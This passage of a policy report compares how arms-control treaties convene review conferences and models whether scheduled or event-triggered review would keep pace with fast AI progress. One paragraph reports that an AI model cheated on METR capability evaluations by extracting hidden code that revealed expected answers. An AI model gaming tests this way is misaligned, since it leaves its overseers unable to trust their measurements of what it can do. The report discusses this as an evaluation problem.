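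The depositaries accepted that they had to hold the conference, though Washington and London opposed it. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1989) proposed a preparatory meeting and a short first session in mid-1990, with the main session in January 1991. The main session opened on 7 January, 885 days after the six states had submitted their proposal and about 22 months after the fortieth request. In this case, waiting for the next scheduled review would have been faster, because the NPT's took place in 1990, although it failed over the same test ban.

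The amendment would have added an article and two protocols banning all nuclear tests. According to the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995), 100 of the 117 parties took part, and most favoured the amendment as the quickest way to end testing. Opponents replied that a simple amendment couldn't settle how to verify a ban on underground tests. Supporters had anticipated this objection, and the proposals before the conference included a verification protocol drafted by VERTIC, a British research group. Britain and the United States still wanted the subject to stay in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva. A British minister, Douglas Hogg, later gave that preference as the reason for his government's vote, according to Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament.

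The parties never adopted the amendment. Instead, they voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to have the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, consult governments and resume the conference when the time was right. Britain and the United States cast the two votes against, but they could not veto the decision because it was procedural.

Alatas's consultations led to an informal meeting on 10 August 1993. The Conference on Disarmament agreed that same day to negotiate a complete test ban, and negotiators finished the treaty in 1996. A UNIDIR history describes the suspended conference as a useful lever for Alatas and his allies in those years, although its author had campaigned for a ban. She gives more weight to the pauses in testing by the Soviet Union in 1991 and by France and the United States in 1992. Congress forced the American pause on President George H. W. Bush by attaching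 it to a spending bill he wanted for other reasons. So the conference kept a ban under discussion, but domestic politics in the nuclear states probably did more to bring about negotiations.

### ENMOD, 2013

The test-ban campaigners had to collect dozens of requests for a conference, whereas ENMOD's parties only had to answer a letter from the depositary, and ten positive answers would have been enough to convene one.

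At their second review in September 1992, the parties asked the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, to poll them on holding another conference if none took place before 2002. UNODA dates that poll to 2013. Even a poll that requires no initiative from the parties can therefore happen about eleven years late if nobody presses the depositary. Fewer than ten of the treaty's roughly 76 parties said yes, so they set no opening date or agenda.

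The first two review conferences left an issue for a third to settle. ENMOD bans hostile changes to the environment only if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Some parties tried to clarify or remove that restriction at both conferences but, according to UNODA, could not reach consensus. Governments may well have judged that a third attempt would also fail.

### The CFE Treaty, 2007

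The CFE Treaty has the fastest procedure of the seven, since a single party's request brings about a conference within 15 days.

On 28 May 2007, Russia used this rule to call a conference. President Vladimir Putin had threatened on 26 April to stop observing the treaty. The parties had signed an adapted version in 1999 to reflect the end of the Warsaw Pact, but the NATO members had not ratified it. According to the OSCE, Russia complained of this "foot-dragging" and of NATO's enlargement. Neither complaint was new. The parties had argued about the adapted treaty at a scheduled review a year earlier without agreeing on a final document, and their next review was not due until 2011. The conference opened on 12 June, the last day the rule allowed.

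Its agenda soon grew well beyond the two complaints. Peuch (2007), in *Russia*, lists six Russian proposals, including bringing the adapted treaty into force by July 2008, lowering the limits for NATO, and bringing the Baltic states under the treaty. Russia also wanted to abolish the limits on weapons in its own border regions, which the adapted treaty would have kept. The NATO members said they would ratify only once Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in 1999.

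On the second day the NATO members circulated a draft final document, reproduced in NATO's *CFE Extraordinary Conference concludes* (2007). It restated their conditions in softer language and proposed another extraordinary conference that autumn. Russia didn't accept the draft. The meeting ended on 15 June without a joint statement, according to the OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of States Parties to CFE Treaty ends in Vienna* (2007).

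Putin signed a decree in July suspending Russia's part in the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. The treaty has no clause that permits suspension, as the American delegate, Daniel Fried, had pointed out in Vienna. Russia withdrew in 2023.

Thirty delegations assembled within two weeks, but that was too little time to settle an eight-year-old dispute. Russia may not have expected a settlement. Peuch quotes the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant*, which called the six proposals an ultimatum and said a clash had been certain before the delegates met. On that reading, the conference let Russia show that it had tried the treaty's procedure before it stopped complying. But Russia's chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, denied that the failure was the end of the matter, and NATO offered another meeting in the autumn, which gave both sides a way to continue.

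### The Biological Weapons Convention, 2022

Fifteen years later Russia again obtained a meeting on its own, this time under the BWC. Its Article V obliges the parties to consult one another about problems. At later review conferences, the parties added a procedure that lets any one of them request a formal consultative meeting. The depositaries must hold an informal meeting on the arrangements within 30 days and open the formal one within 60. The parties set these deadlines in review-conference declarations, so they did not have to amend the treaty.

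Russia made its request on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. The informal meeting took place on 27 July and the formal one opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request. The opening was brief and procedural (UNODA, 2022), and delegates began substantive work on 5 September. The BWC's ninth review conference was due to start in late November, so the special procedure saved about three months.

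The agenda consisted of Russia's allegation that the United States and Ukraine were breaking the treaty at Ukrainian laboratories that received American support. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that 89 parties heard presentations from the three countries in eight closed sessions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many rejected its claims. The parties adopted a report by consensus, but it stated that they had reached no consensus about the outcome.

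In October Russia asked the UN Security Council to order an investigation. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations* that the Council's members found the evidence unconvincing and rejected the proposal. Russia repeated the allegations throughout 2023.

The meeting gave the accused states a formal occasion to answer and showed how isolated Russia was. But the BWC has no inspectors, so the delegates had no independent findings to check the competing presentations against. The only earlier use of the procedure ended much the same way. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spraying a crop pest from an aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the parties could not establish a direct causal link between the aircraft and the infestation.

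### The CCW's first review conference, 1995–96

A single party's request can also lead to new law, as it did under the CCW. From 2 December 1993, after ten years without a conference, any party could request a review.

France led the request for a conference because of landmines. Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, explains that since the negotiators wrote the mine rules, manufacturers had made mines smaller and cheaper and used more plastic, which made them harder to detect. Armies could also now scatter them from the air. By the early 1990s, mines were killing or severely injuring up to an estimated 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The CCW's rules did not apply to civil wars, and fewer than thirty states had joined the convention by the end of 1991.

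A group of parties sent the depositary a formal letter on 22 December 1993. The UN General Assembly had hoped for a conference in 1994, but the parties wanted government experts to prepare it first. The experts met four times between February 1994 and January 1995, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*. The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995, 642 days after the letter.

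France had asked for a full review of the convention, so the agenda covered much more than mines. One committee dealt with the existing rules and another with proposals for new protocols. The second committee took up blinding lasers, which the Red Cross had been studying with outside experts since 1989. It produced a draft in only five meetings, and the parties adopted it on 13 October. The American position was decisive. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that senior officials in the Clinton administration had just reversed a 22-year-old policy of allowing laser weapons on the battlefield. Several countries had been developing such weapons, but none had deployed them in battle, so governments had relatively little to give up.

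Mines were harder to agree on because many armies relied on them. The committee on existing rules held ten meetings without reaching agreement, and the parties had to extend the conference twice. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), the conference's president, Johan Molander of Sweden, told delegates that mines had killed 36 people and wounded 243 in Cambodia alone during the three weeks in Vienna. The number of states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines rose from about twenty at the start of the process to forty by the end. Several major military powers refused, and because decisions required consensus, the other states had to choose between stricter limits and no agreement.

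On 3 May 1996, the parties chose to limit landmines rather than ban them completely. The amended protocol covers civil wars and bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, as well as mines designed to explode when a detector passes over them. It took effect in December 1998, almost five years after the formal letter requesting the conference. The states that wanted a complete ban went outside the CCW and concluded the Ottawa treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

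The request also soon brought more states into the treaty. By the end of 1995 the number of parties had risen from 29 to 56. Mathews notes that the newcomers included important military powers such as the United States. States outside the treaty could attend the conference only as observers, which presumably gave them a reason to join before the bargaining began.

### The Nuclear Safety Convention after Fukushima

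The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and the Nuclear Safety Convention's fifth scheduled review meeting opened 24 days later. That was too soon for a useful review, because the national reports under review predated the accident and engineers were still trying to stabilise the reactors.

The parties were already together, so they could call an extraordinary meeting without a written request, which would have required them to hold it within six months. In April 2011 they agreed to hold one the following year, according to UN News' *Parties to UN-backed pact on nuclear safety commit to review security*. It opened on 27 August 2012, 535 days after the accident and about nineteen months before the next scheduled review in March 2014.

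To prepare, the parties submitted new national reports on the lessons of Fukushima three months in advance. Fourteen parties did not do so, but none of them operated a nuclear power plant. The agenda had six technical topics, from protection against earthquakes and floods to emergency planning, and a separate item on strengthening the convention. The IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) lists two proposed amendments, from Switzerland and Russia.

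Eleven countries drafted changes to the convention's guidance on reporting and peer review, and the parties adopted the revised versions by consensus that week. They also agreed to describe in their next reports how they had reassessed natural hazards and protected their regulators from undue influence. These changes needed no ratification. The proposed amendments to the convention took longer. They went to a working group, and after the 2014 vote the Swiss proposal went on to the diplomatic conference of February 2015. The United States and others opposed it, and the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration almost four years after the accident.

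The declaration's main principle is that new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The parties had already agreed to something very close to this at their 2012 extraordinary meeting. The IAEA's *Main Conclusions of the 2nd Extraordinary Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2012) says that plants should be designed, built and operated to prevent accidents, limit their effects and avoid off-site contamination. The declaration was more detailed and added a commitment to assess existing plants regularly. Even so, the parties agreed on much of the substance at the extraordinary meeting and spent another two and a half years on its legal form.

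National regulators did not wait for either meeting. By August 2012 most countries with nuclear plants had already carried out special safety reviews, and many were adding backup power or cooling equipment. The IAEA had also held a ministerial conference in June 2011 and endorsed an action plan that September. The extraordinary meeting therefore mainly compared and spread measures already under way, which was useful but less demanding than getting reluctant states to act.

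### North Korea and the NPT, 2003

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, addressed to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't provide for the parties to meet and respond. The next review was more than two years away. The parties could have sought a conference by proposing an amendment, but that would have been an artificial way to discuss a withdrawal. Under a rule like the CFE Treaty's, the notice of withdrawal would have triggered a conference by the end of January.

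No party invoked any procedure. The parties' first chance to respond together was an already scheduled preparatory meeting, which opened on 28 April, 108 days after North Korea announced its withdrawal. By then the notice period had run out, however it was counted. Some parties considered the withdrawal invalid and others did not want to say, so the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself and the meeting avoided ruling on the country's status. The next full review opened in May 2005 and failed for other reasons. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

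Before and during the 2005 conference, Canada proposed that the parties meet every year and let a small standing bureau call an extraordinary session if a state gave notice of withdrawal or something else threatened the treaty. Canada made similar proposals in 2010, but the parties have not adopted an emergency procedure.

An emergency conference probably would not have kept North Korea in the treaty. Two other bodies could meet quickly. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council discussed the matter in April but took no action, largely because China was unwilling to press its neighbour. A conference of nearly 190 states working by consensus would have faced the same obstacle. But it might have settled whether the withdrawal was legal and what a departing state had to do with equipment it had acquired as a member, questions that still have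 no agreed answer.

### What set the productive conferences apart

The CCW and Nuclear Safety conferences changed what states were supposed to do, while the meetings on the CFE Treaty and the BWC did not. The test-ban conference falls in between. The number of parties needed to request a conference doesn't explain the difference, since one was enough under three of these treaties, but of those three, only the CCW conference produced new rules. Speed doesn't explain it either, since the two fastest conferences achieved nothing and the slowest, on the test ban, failed to adopt its amendment.

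Preparation helps explain why the slower meetings did better, but it made a difference only where the participants wanted to use it. The CCW's experts had a year of sessions to find out where agreement was possible, and the nuclear regulators arrived with fresh reports. The test-ban campaigners prepared just as thoroughly and had a verification text ready, but the governments with vetoes did not want the ban.

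The subject of the request probably matters more. Mines were injuring people in dozens of countries, and after Fukushima every government with a reactor had to reassure its public, so in both cases the parties could treat the problem as a shared one. Russia's two requests concerned the conduct of particular parties, and those parties had to consent to any conclusion. Fast procedures may attract such disputes, because a government that wants to put an accusation on the record has little reason to wait for experts.

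At the productive conferences, states also had an acceptable fallback. Those that could not get a ban on mines could still improve the rules for using them, and the nuclear states could revise guidance while they argued about an amendment. The test-ban proposal had no such fallback, and neither did Russia's accusation under the BWC, since the United States and Ukraine were unlikely to admit to part of it.

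A special session of the CWC's parties in June 2018 shows that accusations need not end in deadlock. Britain and other states requested it after a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, and repeated chemical attacks in Syria. The session opened about a month after their request. Russia and Syria opposed the main proposal, but the CWC's parties can decide by a two-thirds majority, and they voted 82 to 24 to have the treaty's secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat could start work without the consent of the states that had voted no, but a limit on those states' own weapons would have required their consent.

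That example also shows that conclusions from so few cases are fragile. The seven cases are well documented and were picked for contrast, and they leave out any dispute that governments settled quietly because someone threatened to call a conference. Russia requested two of the five conferences on demand, so part of the pattern may reflect its relations with the West. The labels of success and failure are also debatable. Someone who thinks the test-ban conference hastened the negotiations of 1994 would count it as a success, and someone who wanted a binding rule after Fukushima would call the Vienna Declaration a failure.

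The evidence on fast-moving technology is even more limited. A political grievance, an accident or an accusation prompted most of the requests. A change in weapons technology was a main reason only in the CCW case, and the parties asked for that review only after the new mines had been injuring civilians for years.

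## How far behind does each design fall when AI moves this fast?

The CCW's parties took almost five years to tighten their rules on landmines, counting from the first formal letter to the day the new protocol took effect. How much such a delay matters depends on how far the technology moves in the meantime, and on which part of the delay a timing rule can shorten. It helps to split the convening delay into detection and assembly:

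lag = detection + assembly + decision + entry into force

Detection means noticing that the technology has changed in a way that matters, and assembly means bringing the parties together. In the landmine case, assembly took 21 months from the letter, the decision took another seven, and entry into force took 31 more. Holding the conference the day after the letter would have saved little more than a third of those 59 months.

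Under a scheduled review, the parties meet whether or not anyone has noticed a change. If reviews happen every T months and a change comes at a random time, the wait for the next review is equally likely to be anything from zero to T months, so it averages T/2. A five-year schedule therefore means an average wait of 30 months and a maximum of 60.

With a trigger, the time taken to detect an event adds to the wait. Even after Fukushima, where detection was immediate, the parties took 17.5 months to meet. Reviews scheduled every 35 months would have the same average wait. The average wait under a slow trigger is therefore about as long as under a three-year schedule, though the longest wait is shorter and the parties avoid some unnecessary meetings.

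Detection is harder with AI than with a nuclear accident. The best-known public measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model. After each model's release, METR took 15 days to publish a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro. In August 2026 it still had none for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

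### Counting the delay in doublings

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and times them. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it.

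METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The recent trend is faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and in January 2026 METR estimated 89 days for models since 2024.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar test on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covers the period since late 2024 and, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, assumes 80% reliability and a cap on how much text a model may process.

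The table converts review intervals into doublings and shows how many times longer the tasks would become.

| Trend | Doubling time | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 7 months | 1.7 doublings (3.3 times) | 5.1 (35 times) | 8.6 (380 times) |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 2.6 (5.9 times) | 7.7 (about 200 times) | 12.8 (about 7,000 times) |
| METR, recent trend | 4 months | 3 (8 times) | 9 (512 times) | 15 (32,768 times) |
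| METR, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 4.1 (17 times) | 12.3 (about 5,100 times) | 20.5 (about 1.5 million times) |

This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. If a model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, then after fifteen doublings it could do tasks that take more than 250 working years. No one has a test for tasks that long, and the trend may well stop or change long before then.

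The arithmetic is more useful over shorter periods. If task length doubles every four months, it would double 7.5 times during the 30-month average wait under a five-year schedule, making tasks about 180 times longer. In the 17.5 months after Fukushima, it would double 4.4 times, a factor of 21. The BWC's depositaries took 58 days to open their meeting in 2022, enough time for only about half a doubling. Delays later in the process matter just as much. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure saved seventeen months after London, which is enough time for more than four doublings.

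As AI's task horizon grows, a ban defined by purpose, like the BWC's, can remain relevant through many advances, but a rule that requires safety tests only above a fixed level of performance would become outdated much faster.

### How reliable are the measurements?

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. For example, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

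METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The doubling times therefore apply best to work that a computer can check.

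In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His figures cover only a few months and a few companies, but they may be the better guide if a treaty regulates what AI does in practice.

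AI progress also appears to be speeding up. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

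If that is right, a review interval that seemed short when negotiators chose it can become long, because five years at the new pace would bring as much progress as ten at the old one. Outsiders might not notice the acceleration at first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones), notes that the public models alone are consistent with a steady pace and one step upwards. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. A trigger that relies on public tests would miss it until those models came out.

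### A fair comparison of the two designs

Comparing average waits favors schedules, because parties under a schedule hold conferences whether or not they need them. A fairer test is which design leaves the smaller gap between rule and technology when both use the same number of conferences. Control engineers have studied the same problem in machines, in which a controller can correct an error either at fixed times or when the error passes a limit.

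Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, solved a simple case exactly. They assumed that the error follows a Wiener process, a continuous random walk that is as likely to move up as down at each moment. For a treaty, the error is the gap x between the rule and the technology, and each conference resets it to zero.

Let the random walk have unit variance per month, so that t months after a conference the expected value of x² is t. If the parties meet every h months, x² rises on average from zero to h and then starts again. Its mean over the whole cycle is

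mean squared gap with scheduled reviews = h/2

Now let the parties meet only when the gap reaches a limit, +d or −d. Since the expected value of x² grows by one each month, the walk takes d² months on average to reach the limit. Setting d² = h makes the conferences equally frequent on average in both designs. Between conferences the gap never exceeds the limit and spends most of its time near zero. Åström and Bernhardsson show that its distribution is a triangle with its peak at zero, which has a variance of d²/6. Therefore

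mean squared gap with triggered reviews = h/6

With the same number of conferences, the trigger cuts the mean squared gap to a third, because the parties don't meet while the rule still fits and don't have to wait when it stops fitting early. Åström and Bernhardsson also compared their trigger with a conventional periodic controller and found a ratio of 4.7, but part of that came from a different way of correcting the error, whereas the factor of three comes from timing alone.

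Squaring the gap exaggerates the trigger's advantage. The square root of the mean square gives the gap's typical size, and by that measure the trigger is better by a factor of about 1.7.

Later studies cited in *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) established that no other rule relying only on past observations can do better for this kind of random walk. These results assume that someone watches the gap continuously, but Åström and Bernhardsson also considered checking at short fixed intervals and acting only if the gap is over the limit. For d² = 60, checking every three months raises their result from 10 to about 12.4, so regular tests would keep most of the benefit.

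### What the convening delay costs

In the engineers' model, the correction is immediate, but a treaty conference takes time to open. Suppose it opens L months after the gap reaches the limit, and the parties then write a rule that fits the technology on opening day. The following formula is this report's own derivation.

One cycle now lasts d² + L months on average. To keep the conferences as frequent as before, the parties must choose a lower limit, d² = h − L. Before the gap reaches the limit, x² averages d²/6 over d² months and contributes d⁴/6 to the total. During the delay, x² starts at d² and grows on average by one each month, which contributes d²L + L²/2. Adding the two parts, replacing d² with h − L and dividing by h gives

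mean squared gap with delay L = h/6 + 2L/3 − L²/(3h)

For h = 60 months and L = 17.5, this comes to 10 + 11.7 − 1.7, or about 20 months, compared with 30 for a five-year schedule. The advantage has shrunk from a factor of 3 to 1.5. The table shows other delays for the same five-year average interval.

| Convening delay | Mean squared gap with a trigger | Advantage over a schedule (30) |
|---|---|---|
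| None | 10 | 3.0 |
| 15 days, as under the CFE Treaty | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| 58 days, as under the BWC in 2022 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| 17.5 months | 20 | 1.5 |
| 30 months | 25 | 1.2 |
| 60 months | 30 | None |

In the last row, the parties have to call the next conference as soon as the previous one ends, so event-triggered review works like scheduled review.

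Negotiation and ratification reduce the advantage further. If every new rule takes effect M months after the conference opens under both designs, the mean squared gap rises by M in each. If the decision and entry into force take two years (M = 24), the mean squared gaps become 44 and 54, and the advantage falls to a factor of about 1.2.

A treaty that covers many capabilities also benefits less from a trigger. Suppose that n independent quantities drift at the same rate, and that the parties meet when their combined gap (the sum of the squares) reaches a limit. Without any delay, the trigger's advantage is (n + 2)/n, which is 3 for one quantity, 2 for two and 1.2 for ten. The total gap grows more steadily when a treaty covers more quantities, so it is easier to predict when it will reach the limit. A narrow agreement, for instance on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, would therefore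 gain more from a trigger than a general AI treaty would.

### Steady progress and sudden jumps

If the gap widens by the same amount every month, rather than following a random walk, a trigger has no advantage over a schedule. The gap takes the same number of months to reach a given limit each time, so negotiators can calculate the dates in advance. A trigger and a schedule with the same number of conferences would put them on the same days.

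At the other extreme, the technology stays the same for years and then jumps. After a jump, the rule is out of date for an average of 30 months under a five-year schedule, but only for the convening delay under a trigger. That delay could be 17.5 months or less than two. The trigger's advantage can therefore be much more than threefold, because a trigger with no delay would leave no gap.

Current data on AI fit both pictures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year. Thirteen models set a new record between then and June 2026, all within 2.2 points of the line, or about two months of progress. On this measure,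 parties who wanted to meet after every 14-point rise could have scheduled an annual conference.

The pace of progress has changed before, though, and a trigger protects the parties against such a change even where progress is steady for long periods. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth had nearly doubled around April 2024, from about eight points a year to about fifteen. Negotiators who chose a five-year interval just before that change would have expected about 40 points of progress between reviews and would be on course for about 75. A trigger set at 40 points would have brought the conference forward by more than two years.

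Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, looks much more like a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under standard test conditions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions about two months later. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, calls this "a noticeable step-function change" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are two models from one company, so the jump in the field as a whole may have been smaller.

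Part of such a jump can come from how the test is run. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own system for carrying its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for the older model. Under the standard conditions, Astra's score also varied with the amount of reasoning, from 38.6% at the "medium" setting to 54.8% at "high", so that setting would have determined whether a treaty trigger set at 50% fired. With the score now close to 100%, the benchmark can hardly register another jump.

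Whether to treat AI progress as smooth or sudden depends on what the treaty regulates. An average over many benchmarks smooths out sudden gains in particular abilities. It may suit an agreement on general capabilities, but a rule about one dangerous ability has to account for sudden gains in that ability.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume perfect detection. A constant detection delay is easy to add because it only lengthens L. Six more months would raise the mean squared gap from 20 to 22.6. Missed triggers are a bigger problem. Guo and Kostina (2019), in *Optimal Causal Rate-Constrained Sampling of the Wiener Process*, studied a sender who reports on a random walk only when it passes a limit. When no message comes, the receiver learns that the walk is still within the limit. Similarly, if a treaty's trigger is reliable, the parties could take the absence of a conference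 as a sign that the rules still fit. But if companies don't disclose AI incidents until much later, the absence of a conference could equally mean that the parties haven't yet heard about an incident.

The model also leaves out strategy, since it treats change as a random walk. In practice, a government can request a conference to embarrass a rival, and a company can time a release or keep an AI model's results below a known threshold. Engineers have a rough counterpart in worst-case analysis, which assumes the most damaging disturbance instead of a random one. In that setting, the benefit of a trigger can disappear. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) reports that a triggered controller that acts less often than the best periodic one cannot achieve a lower worst-case ratio of error to disturbance.

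Scheduled review can also outperform event-triggered review when there are many participants. *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling* (2023) discusses an earlier finding that periodic control outperforms event-based control in one setting where many separate agents must reach a common value. Those agents are machines following simple rules, so the finding is at most a reason not to assume that the threefold advantage applies to a treaty with nearly 200 parties.

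The model's most serious omission is deadlock. Every conference in the model closes the gap, but the NPT's parties adopted a final document at only four of their eleven review conferences. If each scheduled conference succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a failed one leaves the gap unchanged, the mean squared gap is (h/2) × (2 − p)/p. With h = 60 and p = 4/11, it rises from 30 to 135.

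The NPT's record is only a rough guide to p, since its final documents don't change binding rules and some of its failures had related causes. Still, failures at the NPT's rate would raise the mean squared gap by 105, while replacing a five-year schedule with a trigger that takes 17.5 months would lower it by only 10 if every conference succeeded. After a failed conference under a trigger, the gap would still be over the limit, so the treaty would have to specify whether the parties must meet again at once or wait for a new event.

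## Who decides that the event has happened?

For an event to trigger a review, someone has to establish what happened, and someone needs the right to call a conference about it. They may not be the same people. The formulas for event triggers are written as if everyone can see when the technology has outgrown the rule. But for about four weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI knew about a break-in at an Australian government website that the government had not noticed.

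A treaty can give the right to call a conference to any single party, to a set share of the parties, or to a secretariat or expert body. It can also require the depositary to convene a conference when a defined event occurs, without anyone having to decide whether to call it.

### How many requests should it take?

Suppose that a treaty has twelve parties. When an event really calls for a conference, each party recognises it with probability 0.7. When a harmless event looks similar, each party mistakes it for a real one with probability 0.1. The parties judge independently, and each asks for a conference whenever it believes the event is real. The chance that at least k of them ask is

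P(k or more requests) = sum of C(12, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(12 − j), for j from k to 12

Here p is 0.7 for a real event and 0.1 for a harmless one, and C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j parties out of twelve. If one request is enough, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^12, so a harmless event leads to a conference 72% of the time.

The table compares three thresholds. In the last two columns, the parties form three blocs of four, and the members of a bloc always act together.

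| Request threshold | False triggers, independent parties | Real events caught, independent parties | False triggers, three blocs | Real events caught, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 72% | Almost 100% | 27% | 97% |
| One third (four) | 2.6% | 99.8% | 27% | 97% |
| Majority (seven) | 0.005% | 88% | 2.8% | 78% |

As long as the parties judge independently, raising the threshold from one request to four removes nearly all the false triggers and causes almost no real events to be missed. Raising it to seven removes the remaining false triggers, but about one real event in eight then fails to trigger a review.

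False triggers matter more if harmless events are common. With ten harmless events for every real one, 88% of the conferences under a single-party rule would be unnecessary. The share would be 20% under a one-third rule and close to zero under a majority rule.

Alliances change these results a great deal. If the twelve parties form three blocs of four, the treaty has only three independent judgments. A one-third threshold is then no stricter than a single-party one, because one mistaken bloc is enough to cause a false trigger under either. A majority takes two blocs, which keeps false triggers down to 2.8% but misses more than a fifth of real events. Shared information can have the same effect without any alliance. If all twelve governments rely on one company's account of an incident, they will probably all be right or all be wrong.

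Negotiators could therefore require requests to come from different groups of states, much as the Montreal Protocol does with votes on contested adjustments. In the example, a rule of four requests from at least two blocs works as well as the plain one-third rule when parties judge independently, and gives the same results as a majority rule when they act in blocs.

The threshold also determines whether the states with the leading AI companies can prevent a conference. Suppose the United States leads one of three blocs and China another. The third bloc can meet a one-third threshold alone, but a majority must include the American or Chinese bloc. If an American or Chinese company caused the event and its government's bloc refuses to ask for a conference, a one-third threshold still leads to a conference 91% of the time, because either of the other blocs can meet it alone. A majority threshold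 requires both of them, so it leads to a conference only 49% of the time.

But a conference that the leading powers did not want may achieve little, as the test-ban campaigners found in 1991. A conference on an AI incident would also depend on the leading powers for information, because most of the relevant companies and records are on their territory. A low threshold still seems worthwhile if the aim is to make a government explain an incident in front of the others. If the aim is a new limit on AI development, the other parties may do better to wait until at least one leading power wants to negotiate.

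### The WHO's emergency committees

The best-known expert who makes this kind of decision is the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A declaration leads to temporary recommendations to governments, but it doesn't convene a treaty conference or change the regulations. It is therefore comparable to only the first step of treaty review, deciding that something serious has happened.

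The process usually starts with the country concerned. *Global Public Health Security* lists four questions its government must answer: whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO's staff then examine the event and convene an emergency committee of independent experts, according to *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article on African health security. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. The affected government can argue its case but cannot veto the decision.

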